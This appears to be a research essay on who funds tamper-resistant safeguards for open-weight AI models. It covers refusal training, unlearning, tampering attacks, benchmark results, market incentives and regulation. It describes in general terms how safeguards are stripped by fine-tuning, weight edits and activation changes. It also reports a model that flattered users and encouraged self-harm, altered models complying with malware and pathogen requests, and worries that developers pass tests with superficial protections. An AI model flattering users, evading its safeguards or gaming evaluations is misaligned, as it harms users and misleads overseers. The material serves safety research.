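# Tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight AI models: who pays for the research, and whether its results justify the cost

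## Open weights, safeguards and tampering

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a protection that a developer builds into an AI model and that should keep working after others retrain or edit the model. Research on such safeguards mostly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Developers can put protections around a model that stays on their own servers and repair them later, but a downloaded model comes with only the protections built into it.

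Calls to spend more on tamper-resistance research are easy to find. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe more targeted investment as essential, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers to invest in safeguards, though it describes them as early-stage and technically demanding. These calls raise the questions of who would pay for the work and whether the results so far justify more money. Some drugs face a similar funding problem. The FDA, the US drug regulator, describes some treatments as "orphaned" because companies had too little financial incentive to keep developing them. The U.S. Code (2021) extends the rare-disease category to more common diseases if a company cannot reasonably expect sales to cover a drug's cost. Tamper resistance is "commercially orphaned" in much the same sense, because a great many people might benefit from it,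 but those who release and use open-weight models have little reason to buy it.

### What publication gives away

A language model consists of a fairly standard program and a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, then repeats this many thousands of times. Each adjustment, made on one batch of examples, is called a training step. The weights give the finished model all its abilities, from French grammar to virology.

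The main training run is the expensive part of building a model, and most organisations cannot afford it. Publishing the weights gives everyone the resulting model. Startups can build on it without asking permission, and outside researchers can examine it directly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release made independent safety research possible on a system close to the best then available. People with worse intentions have the same freedom to use and modify an open-weight model. This matters more as the models improve, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones.

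A company with a closed model sells access through an online service, so every request passes through machines it controls. It can filter out dangerous questions and answers, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close the accounts of people who break its rules. If these measures fail, it can patch the model or withdraw it.

Publishing the weights undoes each of these controls because they depend on users reaching the model through the developer. A content filter is a separate program, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it off. They have no account for the developer to close, and the developer can't monitor their requests. Developers do publish filters alongside their weights, which helps users who want them.

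Developers also cannot fully withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. OpenAI could stop offering that model, which would make it harder to find, but it could not recall the copies.

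Modified copies are already common. Özcan and colleagues count thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on Hugging Face with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Users don't always know that their copy has been modified. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA have warned companies that somebody may have altered or repackaged a model before it reaches them, and that the original developer's safeguards may be missing.

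### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Any safeguard therefore has to be in the weights themselves. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to produce a model that contains no dangerous information.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines new requests of the same sort. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the primary safeguard against malicious use. The training does not remove the underlying knowledge, so a model that has learned virology from scientific papers still contains that knowledge after it learns to decline questions about it. Attackers can get around refusals with specially written prompts, known as jailbreaks. If they also have the weights, they can retrain the model, and Hossain and colleagues cite several studies in which a few harmful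 examples were enough to suppress refusals.

To explain why safeguards are easy to remove, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues. According to that work, fine-tuning, meaning further training after the main run, rarely changes what a model is capable of. It adds a thin "wrapper" on top, which a little more fine-tuning removes.

A model that lacks hazardous knowledge is harder to misuse. Removing its refusals is not enough, because the model still cannot supply the answers, so an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on the subject. Developers try to produce such models by filtering hazardous documents out of the training data, or by unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge that a model already has.

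O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might if the model had a search tool. Casper and colleagues review evidence that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering field can leave a lasting gap in a model's abilities, but that filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not.

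The two kinds of safeguard are hard to tell apart by questioning the model. If it gives a wrong answer about a virus, it may never have learned the fact, or the fact may still be there and brief training would bring it back. Researchers therefore have to attack the model to find out which.

### Kinds of tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights, or the internal signals it computes while running, to remove a safeguard or add a harmful ability. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tampering from attacks that work only through the text of a prompt. Tampering attacks fall into three broad classes.

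An attacker can fine-tune the released model on new examples that show it complying with harmful requests or teach it a hazardous subject. Methods that train a small add-on and leave most of the weights unchanged have made this cheap. Hossain and colleagues distinguish such malicious tampering from accidental cases, where a company fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals.

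**Direct editing of the weights** changes a model without further training. People may delete some weights (pruning), combine the weights of two models (merging), or store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine (quantization). They do all of these for ordinary engineering reasons. But according to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while its performance on other tasks stays intact.

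**Intervention while the model runs.** As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Whoever runs the model can alter these activations to make it more likely to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, without changing the published weights.

Research has concentrated on fine-tuning, so a published claim of tamper resistance is often little evidence of resistance to pruning, merging or altered activations. Even against fine-tuning, nobody claims an absolute defence. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The practical aim is to make tampering laborious, so resistance is a matter of degree.

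### How researchers measure resistance

Researchers most often measure tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands. Steps are easy to count but hard to compare, because one step may use a handful of short examples or a large batch of long ones. Some researchers also report how much attack data was used in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. O'Brien and colleagues give both figures for their filtered models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats.

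The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost only roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Casper and colleagues say more generally that thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether collecting the training data would be a more serious obstacle. If it is, the token count is a better measure of an attacker's difficulties than the step count or the computing bill.

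Other measures describe what the attacker ends up with. The usual measure for refusals is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers after the attack. Counting answers alone can mislead, because a badly damaged model may answer every request with nonsense. Hossain and colleagues use a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 that also reflects how specific and convincing an answer is. Their main comparison includes only attacks that lower the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%.

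The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, each with four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes the public set as having 3,668. Because publishing dangerous questions would defeat the purpose, the test covers material that is close to the dangerous knowledge or a component of it. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together.

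On WMDP-Bio, the biology part, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, well above chance. They therefore used a reduced set of 868 questions, leaving out those that three other models could answer from the options alone.

Results from Che and colleagues show how to read such scores. They used several unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. Then they attacked each version with prompts and by tampering. The table compares the original model with two of the defended versions, one using RMU, a method credited to Li and colleagues, and the other using TAR, which was designed specifically to resist tampering. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, rescaled here from 0 to 1, tests conversation.

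| Model | WMDP-Bio, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 0.78 |
| With RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 0.68 |
| With TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 0.12 |

RMU lowered the score from 70% to 26%, close to random guessing, and reduced the MMLU score by 5 points. An attacker limited to prompts raised the score to 34%, while one who could tamper with the model raised it to 57%, recovering 31 of the 44 points lost to unlearning. Most of the knowledge had evidently remained accessible, although some of those 31 points may reflect a recovered ability to take multiple-choice tests.

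TAR looks far better on the same comparison, since tampering raised its score by only 8 points. The last column shows what that resistance cost. Che and colleagues combine the two sides in an "unlearning score", which they calculate before any attack:

(fall in WMDP-Bio score − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio score − 0.25)

General ability is a weighted average of MMLU, MT-Bench and a third test, with MT-Bench counting for half. A score of 1 means the model has dropped to chance on hazardous biology and lost no general ability. RMU scores (0.44 − 0.06) ÷ 0.45, or 0.84. TAR scores (0.42 − 0.38) ÷ 0.45, or 0.09, because the model lost almost as much general ability as hazardous knowledge. The TAR model often had trouble producing fluent text, so its 36% after tampering is weak evidence that the method could protect a model people would want to use.

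## Why neither users nor developers pay for tamper resistance

If a developer adopted TAR, it and its users would bear the loss of fluency, while most of the people the safeguard might protect would never use the model. Tamper resistance therefore mainly produces what economists call a positive externality, a benefit to people outside the transaction. The price does not reflect that benefit, so buyers and sellers have little reason to take it into account.

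### What each party gains and loses

A medical software firm that uses an open-weight model to summarise patient records probably chose it so that the firm could train the model on its own records and run it on its own machines. A large group of technology companies gave similar reasons in a July 2026 open letter published by Microsoft (2026), writing that open weights let organisations control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on a single provider.

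A tamper-resistant safeguard restrains whoever holds the weights, here the firm itself. The firm doesn't intend to build a weapon, so it gains almost nothing from a model that would still refuse to help build one after retraining. It gains a little from refusals that survive ordinary fine-tuning, which can accidentally damage a model's safeguards. Standard tests often miss this damage, according to research cited in *Beyond the Binary*. But the firm could instead run better tests after fine-tuning, or put a filter in front of the model. Neither makes the model harder to adapt, whereas a safeguard that resists harmful retraining may also hinder harmless retraining.

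Some users want a model without lasting safeguards. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself against an attack by an OpenAI model, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. A security team in that position would consider it a defect if it could not remove the model's refusals.

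Developers also have reasons to keep the weights easy to change. Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released a large open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026. The company says in its launch post, *Inkling* (2026), that it published the full weights so that people can "make it their own". According to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'*, the company plans to earn its money from Tinker, a service on which customers fine-tune models, rather than from Inkling itself. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reports that the company is focusing on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. A safeguard that made Inkling harder to fine-tune would damage the service the company sells.

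The developer also pays directly for the safeguard's computation and staff time, and the model may lose some general ability. The computing bill need not be large. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computation of the training run that followed, though it also threw out many harmless documents. They also point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filtering has failed, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

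A developer that pays for tamper resistance might avoid some blame if somebody misuses its model. But an open-weight model is often modified and redistributed several times, sometimes in different countries, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it harder to establish who is responsible for a harm. The developer can also forbid harmful uses in its licence, which costs almost nothing, although the licence is hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Chinese users who allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that Meta's terms prohibited.

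Hosting platforms would benefit more clearly. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*), and Casper and colleagues report that such platforms struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules. If safeguards were harder to remove, platforms would have fewer such models to look for. But a platform does not train the models it hosts, so it cannot build the protection into them. It could refuse to host unprotected models, but it would lose many of the modified versions that bring people to the site, and their makers could upload them elsewhere.

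The people with the most to gain from tamper resistance are those whom a misused model would harm. Some are already identifiable. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. The potential victims of an engineered disease are much harder to identify, since they could be almost anyone. Each faces a small, unknown risk, and they have no practical way to jointly pay every developer in the world for protection. If some of them did pay, everyone else would get the same protection for free.

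### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that adding a safeguard to a model would bring its developer and users a private gain *b* of $1 million, by reducing embarrassing failures and perhaps attracting a few cautious customers. The cost to them, *c*, is $4 million, which covers the developer's extra work and what both lose because the model is slightly less capable and harder to adapt. The safeguard also prevents expected harm to everybody else, *S*, of $30 million.

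| | Gain | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and users | $1 million (*b*) | $4 million (*c*) | −$3 million |
| Everybody else | $30 million (*S*) | none | +$30 million |
| Everyone together | $31 million | $4 million | +$27 million |

Society would come out $27 million ahead, but the developer and its users would lose $3 million, so they leave the safeguard out. This happens whenever *b* is smaller than *c*, however large *S* is. An outside funder could change the decision by paying slightly more than *c* − *b*, which is $3 million here. A government could do the same by making release without the safeguard at least that much more expensive.

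The example assumes a value for *S*, but most of the uncertainty is in that value. A benefit of $30 million could come from lowering the chance of a $30 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of such a rare event. The safeguard may also fail. If it works with probability *p* and the other figures stay the same, it is worth having only when *b* + *pS* is greater than *c*, which here requires *p* to be above 10%. Externalities can therefore explain the lack of private funding, but they don't show that public or charitable money would be well spent.

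Companies have even less reason to pay for the research than for the safeguard. Once somebody publishes a working method, competitors can use it without paying to develop it. A company could keep the method secret, but outsiders would find it harder to check. Casper and colleagues call the science of managing these risks a collective good that will need collective effort.

### Free substitutes and safeguards that buyers cannot check

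The example also leaves out competition. Users who dislike a safeguard can download a similar model without one, usually for free, and so can attackers.

Suppose a second developer offers an equally capable model with no lasting protection. If only the first developer adds the safeguard, it still spends $4 million and gains at most $1 million, but attackers use the other model, and the public benefit falls from $30 million to almost nothing. Both developers would have to protect their models to produce the full benefit. That would cost $8 million and leave society $24 million better off overall, but each developer would lose $3 million. A charitable funder would therefore achieve little by paying only one of them, and would do more good by funding a method that both could adopt cheaply, or by protecting a model so far ahead of other open-weight models that attackers had no good substitute.

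The same comparison with existing models affects real release decisions. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the company mainly asked whether publishing Inkling would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose, and concluded that this was unlikely. The company did not treat the comparison as sufficient, and also considered whether features such as Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Still, each unprotected model in circulation makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison. The test is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer applies it, none is accountable for the combined risk of their models.

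Buyers also have trouble telling a good safeguard from a bad one. A firm can check in an afternoon whether a model writes good French, but to check whether a safeguard resists tampering, it would have to attack the model, which is difficult to do thoroughly. Casper and colleagues explain that even one type of fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, its length and the size of each adjustment to the weights, and a safeguard that holds against one version may fail against another. Trying every combination would take too much computation, and there is no standard procedure for choosing among them.

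If buyers can't tell which safeguards are better, they won't pay more for them. A developer that spends $4 million on a real safeguard then earns no more from it than a competitor that merely claims to have one. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests may encourage developers to pass evaluations with superficial protections. They add that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safeguard testing by outside researchers. Documentation may not help much either. In *Inkling*, a short note on the launch of the model of that name, Willison (2026) remarked that its model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing, was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

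Better tests would let a funder or regulator judge what its money or rules had achieved, but they would not by themselves make the medical software firm want a safeguard that mostly protects strangers.

### Reputation, regulation and usefulness

Companies do pay for some kinds of safety research. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into the category that fitted it best. Of these, 31 were about training models with human feedback, 19 were about understanding models' internal workings, and only two were about unlearning dangerous abilities.

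The count describes the field as it stood two years ago. It leaves out unpublished work, as well as papers on removing personal data from a model, which the researchers considered less relevant to large-scale risks. The three companies mainly sold access to closed models, so the count is weak evidence of what open-weight developers were doing.

Because companies keep some research to themselves, Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives companies have to do research: reputation, regulation and usefulness. They left out the personal values of staff and managers because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topics. The usefulness incentive is strong for training on human feedback, which researchers first developed as a safety technique. It also made chatbots more helpful to customers, so companies could justify the expense even if they cared nothing about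 the safety benefit.

By contrast, Delaney and colleagues did not expect unlearning to make AI systems more useful, except that a company could use a less risky system in more settings. They thought it might protect a company's reputation by preventing embarrassing failures, such as a model revealing information about private individuals. They also mentioned the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased, and the possibility that governments will require companies to make a formal case that a product is safe. Evidence that a model had unlearned a dangerous subject could strengthen that case.

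Overall, they called unlearning compatible with companies' incentives and expected the three companies to do somewhat more of it. They did not include it among the three areas they named as likely to progress slowly without outside money. Their study is therefore weaker evidence that the market neglects this work than the figure of two papers in 80 suggests.

This reasoning applies only partly to open-weight models. A closed-model company needs unlearning to work only against customers who can send prompts or, at most, use a fine-tuning service that the company controls. It can satisfy many of its customers and regulators with a method that would fail within minutes against someone with the weights. An open-weight developer also has a weaker reputational incentive, because it can blame whoever modified the model.

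Closed-model companies have one reason to want resistance to fine-tuning. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. A company that sells such a service could benefit from a more durable safeguard. But it can also inspect the training data that customers upload and refuse suspicious jobs, and neither requires changing the model.

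A safeguard that survived tampering could be worth more to an open-weight developer whose model is too dangerous to publish without protection. It would allow a release that could not otherwise go ahead, so the private gain *b* might exceed the cost. Thinking Machines comes close to this position when it proposes to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. But a developer has this incentive only if it would otherwise hold the model back, because one willing to publish anyway can avoid the expense.

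### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues examined what open-weight developers had published about their safeguards. On 15 October 2025 they identified the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released general-purpose models that year, then took the most popular model family from each. These families included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers read the technical reports and model cards for any mention of five kinds of safeguard.

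| Kind of safeguard | Families whose documents mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 |
| Tests of the model under tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 |

Only the gpt-oss family had tampering tests, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. Some of the six mentions of data selection refer to safety training at a later stage rather than filtering of the original training data. Casper and colleagues also looked at image and video models commonly used for deepfakes, and none of the models' developers mentioned tamper-resistant training either.

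The researchers warn that a safeguard may exist even if a developer doesn't mention it, and that they did not judge how good the reported measures were. They suggest that the gaps may arise because developers don't use these techniques, use them without saying so, or have no effective ones to use. If no effective techniques exist, the absence of buyers is poor evidence that developers and users don't want them.

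Lack of demand and lack of good methods probably reinforce each other. Casper and colleagues say incentives for private actors to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models are "currently limited", and describe the work as a high-risk investment with limited reward. Yet several of the ten organisations had released separate filter models, so they were evidently willing to pay for safety tools that users could switch off.

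gpt-oss is no longer the only prominent open-weight model whose developer reports having tampered with it before release. Inkling came out nine months after the review's cut-off date, and its developer, Thinking Machines, reports a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. It also reports tests by four outside organisations, one of which, FAR.AI, examined dangerous knowledge and hacking. NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, mentions tests on versions with their refusals suppressed, to estimate what Inkling could do without its safeguards.

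Such tests measure how dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards fail, but they do not make the safeguards harder to remove. Thinking Machines describes the reduction of dangerous abilities through data selection or later training as "an active research question rather than an established solution". Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists fine-tuning among the purposes of the release, which is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. NVIDIA advises companies that build on Inkling to add their own content filters, monitoring and limits on use.

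Thinking Machines has also begun to fund work on the wider problem. It calls safe open-weight models "public goods", the economists' term for things people can enjoy without paying, such as street lighting. In August 2026 it offered grants of up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models, including work on making them safer to release. The grants come as credits for its fine-tuning service, according to Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). These credits also bring researchers to its product, so a developer can have some private reason to support such research.

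### Whether the law creates demand

A legal duty could give developers a reason to pay even if their customers never ask for protection. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that liability creates economic incentives that technical safeguards alone do not. In the invented example, a developer that expected to pay $5 million in damages for releasing an unprotected model would save money by spending $4 million on the safeguard, if the safeguard spared it those damages.

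The European Union has gone furthest towards such duties. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Models in this category face heavier obligations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token of training text. Inkling uses about 41 billion parameters at a time and trained on 45 trillion tokens, so by this estimate its training took roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Many smaller open-weight models fall well below it.

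In July 2025 the EU also published the final version of a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code advises open-weight developers to adopt core technical safety measures before release. Because they can hardly monitor a model afterwards, it encourages them to concentrate on built-in safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model. Mistral, the best-known European open-weight developer, reportedly agreed to follow the code.

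This emphasis on safeguards before release could create demand for tamper resistance, depending largely on how regulators test the safeguards. Ordinary refusal training may be enough if regulators test the model as published. If they fine-tune it first, as an attacker would, the developer needs either a safeguard that survives fine-tuning or evidence that the model is harmless without one.

The rules do less about the people who remove safeguards. Gomes explains that someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification is significant, and that European guidelines do not count minor adjustments. Removing refusals takes too little computation to count as significant. The EU's revised product liability directive covers companies that deploy modified models, which gives the medical software firm a stronger reason to want refusals that survive its own fine-tuning,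 so *b* rises somewhat. The directive has little effect on a criminal who modifies a model for private use, and Gomes acknowledges that liability does not address non-commercial misuse.

The United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models in July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*. A year later, after the attack on Hugging Face, American lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, AsiaOne reported. Such a rule would create direct demand for tamper resistance if it applied to open-weight models, because a switch inside a downloaded model is useful only if the person holding the weights cannot remove it. If nobody could build a switch that resisted removal, the rule would effectively ban publishing weights.

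National rules also don't remove free substitutes, because developers abroad can keep releasing unprotected models that people inside the country can download. Gomes expects restrictions that offer no supervised alternative to push users towards informal channels and foreign suppliers, where regulators have even less oversight.

Many companies oppose prohibiting open-weight models. Their July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urged American policymakers to support these models and avoid premature restrictions. The letter had 25 signatories on the day it was published (Ergocun, 2026, *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models for AI leadership*) and soon had 32, including NVIDIA, Meta, IBM, OpenAI and Hugging Face (Xinhua, 2026, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*). Microsoft closed the list after more than 270 companies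 and organisations had signed.

The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued against a ban because defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and because relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They expected a broad community of researchers to find weaknesses and develop safeguards over time. Ergocun reports that they also asked policymakers to invest in shared resources such as datasets and evaluation methods, which suggests that they did not expect the market to supply enough of them.

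The threat of a ban gives these companies a common interest in tamper resistance, since a working safeguard would weaken the argument for prohibition. Casper and colleagues similarly say that managing the risks can protect the benefits of open models from a backlash. But protection against a ban would be another shared benefit. If one signatory paid for successful research, the other 270 or so would keep their freedom to publish and use open weights without contributing anything.

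## What users and developers do pay for

Users and developers mostly put their money and effort into things other than safeguards that survive tampering, as we would expect if they gain little from such safeguards. Many users look for models with the safeguards already removed. Developers give away filters that users can switch off, and some developers test how dangerous a model could become before they publish it. Customers do pay for solutions to a few related problems, such as protecting a fine-tuning service, and that work might also help with open-weight models.

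### Models with the safeguards removed

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on a free tool that strips the safeguards from open-weight models. The Irish Times carried the report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. In it, the tool's creator said that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times.

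Both figures come from someone with an interest in making the tool look popular. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because one person may try several versions and automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly. The original gpt-oss-120b alone had more than 3 million downloads a month, so even if the author's figure is right, altered copies are probably a small share of open-weight model downloads. Still, 13 million is too many to come from a few enthusiasts.

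A count that doesn't depend on the author comes from NPR, the American public radio network. Its story, carried by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, reports more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR's count probably overlaps with the earlier one, so the two can't simply be added. The 6,000 models are about 0.3% of the more than two million public models on the site, but many of those two million never had any refusals to remove.

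A tenfold rise in copies may also reflect how easy they are to make more than how many people want them, because when making a copy takes almost no effort, people will make many that hardly anybody uses. The head of Alice, an AI security company, told NPR that removing safeguards used to take a senior specialist and that anyone with a cheap laptop can now do it. Financial Times reporters stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes.

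Payment is better evidence of demand. A Palo Alto startup founded in 2025 sells access to altered open-weight models that it runs on its own servers. On 31 August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, without many of the usual safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The trade publication SC Media reported that customers can use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it, so they need neither hardware nor expertise. In October the company added a cheaper version based on a DeepSeek model, Wright (2026) reported in Gizmodo. None of these reports gives sales figures. Still, the company is charging for something close to what people can download free, so it evidently expects enough of them to pay for the convenience.

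Some users have good reasons for wanting such a model. Companies hire security specialists to attack their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do, and a model that refuses to write attack code is little use for that. SC Media reports that some security firms find unrestricted models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. A researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

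Other users are tired of being refused. When Anthropic released its closed model Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it rejected harmless requests because they touched on cybersecurity or biology, according to Gizmodo.

Hugging Face turned to an open model during the July 2026 attack because of the same problem. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. This meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the safeguards of the closed models they tried first could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials in-house.

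Hugging Face doesn't mention removing any safeguards from GLM-5.2, so it needed a capable model under its own control, but not necessarily an altered one. The company also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Some people want altered models for harmful purposes. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the removal tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. According to Wright, the startup's model complied when TechCrunch asked for password-stealing code and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, but SC Media reports that the company had no robust way to verify who its customers were. Nobody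 knows how much of the use is harmful, because most altered models run on private computers.

In the invented example, all these users add to *c*, the private cost of a safeguard, because they would lose something they want. The amount depends on what the safeguard covers. Most of the legitimate demand concerns cybersecurity or mistaken refusals. A security tester would lose almost nothing from a safeguard confined to dangerous work with pathogens, but would switch to another model if the safeguard made every refusal permanent.

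### Filters that users control

The startup also sells a moderation layer in which customers can set their own limits. Companies that put a chatbot in front of the public usually want safeguards, but they want to choose them.

Developers of open-weight models supply separate filter models. In October 2025 OpenAI released two, one larger and one smaller, which it made by further training its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a company writes a policy in ordinary language, and the filter reads it each time it checks a message. The filter can check users' messages, the main model's answers, or whole conversations. It labels the content under the policy and gives its reasoning, which staff can read.

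Older filters learned one fixed set of rules from many labelled examples, so changing the rules meant retraining the filter. With this design, a company only has to edit the policy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI first built the approach for its own use, and developed the released models with the chat platform Discord, the company SafetyKit, and ROOST, an organisation that makes open safety tools. OpenAI later published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers because developers had trouble defining what they wanted the filter to catch.

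The filters are free to download, but developing them cost OpenAI money, and a company that uses one pays to run a second model. Discord's involvement suggests that at least some businesses consider the result worth their staff's time. All of these companies are protecting their own services from their own users, though, and a better filter does not stop someone who downloads gpt-oss to misuse it.

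### Testing for the worst case before release

Developers also pay to evaluate their models before release. Google told the Financial Times that its open models go through "rigorous internal safety evaluations" before launch. A person close to Meta said that the company holds back versions it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce the danger.

OpenAI described one such test in detail when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers usually report how often the released model refuses unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker will modify the model first. So they tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget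 in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training rewards successful attempts. They first produced a version that almost never refused unsafe prompts and could keep its scores on general tests.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web while it worked. The exercises included public and in-house biology questions, as well as laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find mistakes that another OpenAI model had inserted. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, which involve finding a hidden string of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system or solving a similar puzzle. The model could run commands on a computer and browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

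They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test of the retrained gpt-oss | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
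|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | 1 point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers on stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
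| Professional-level hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Break-ins to simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The outside tests came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

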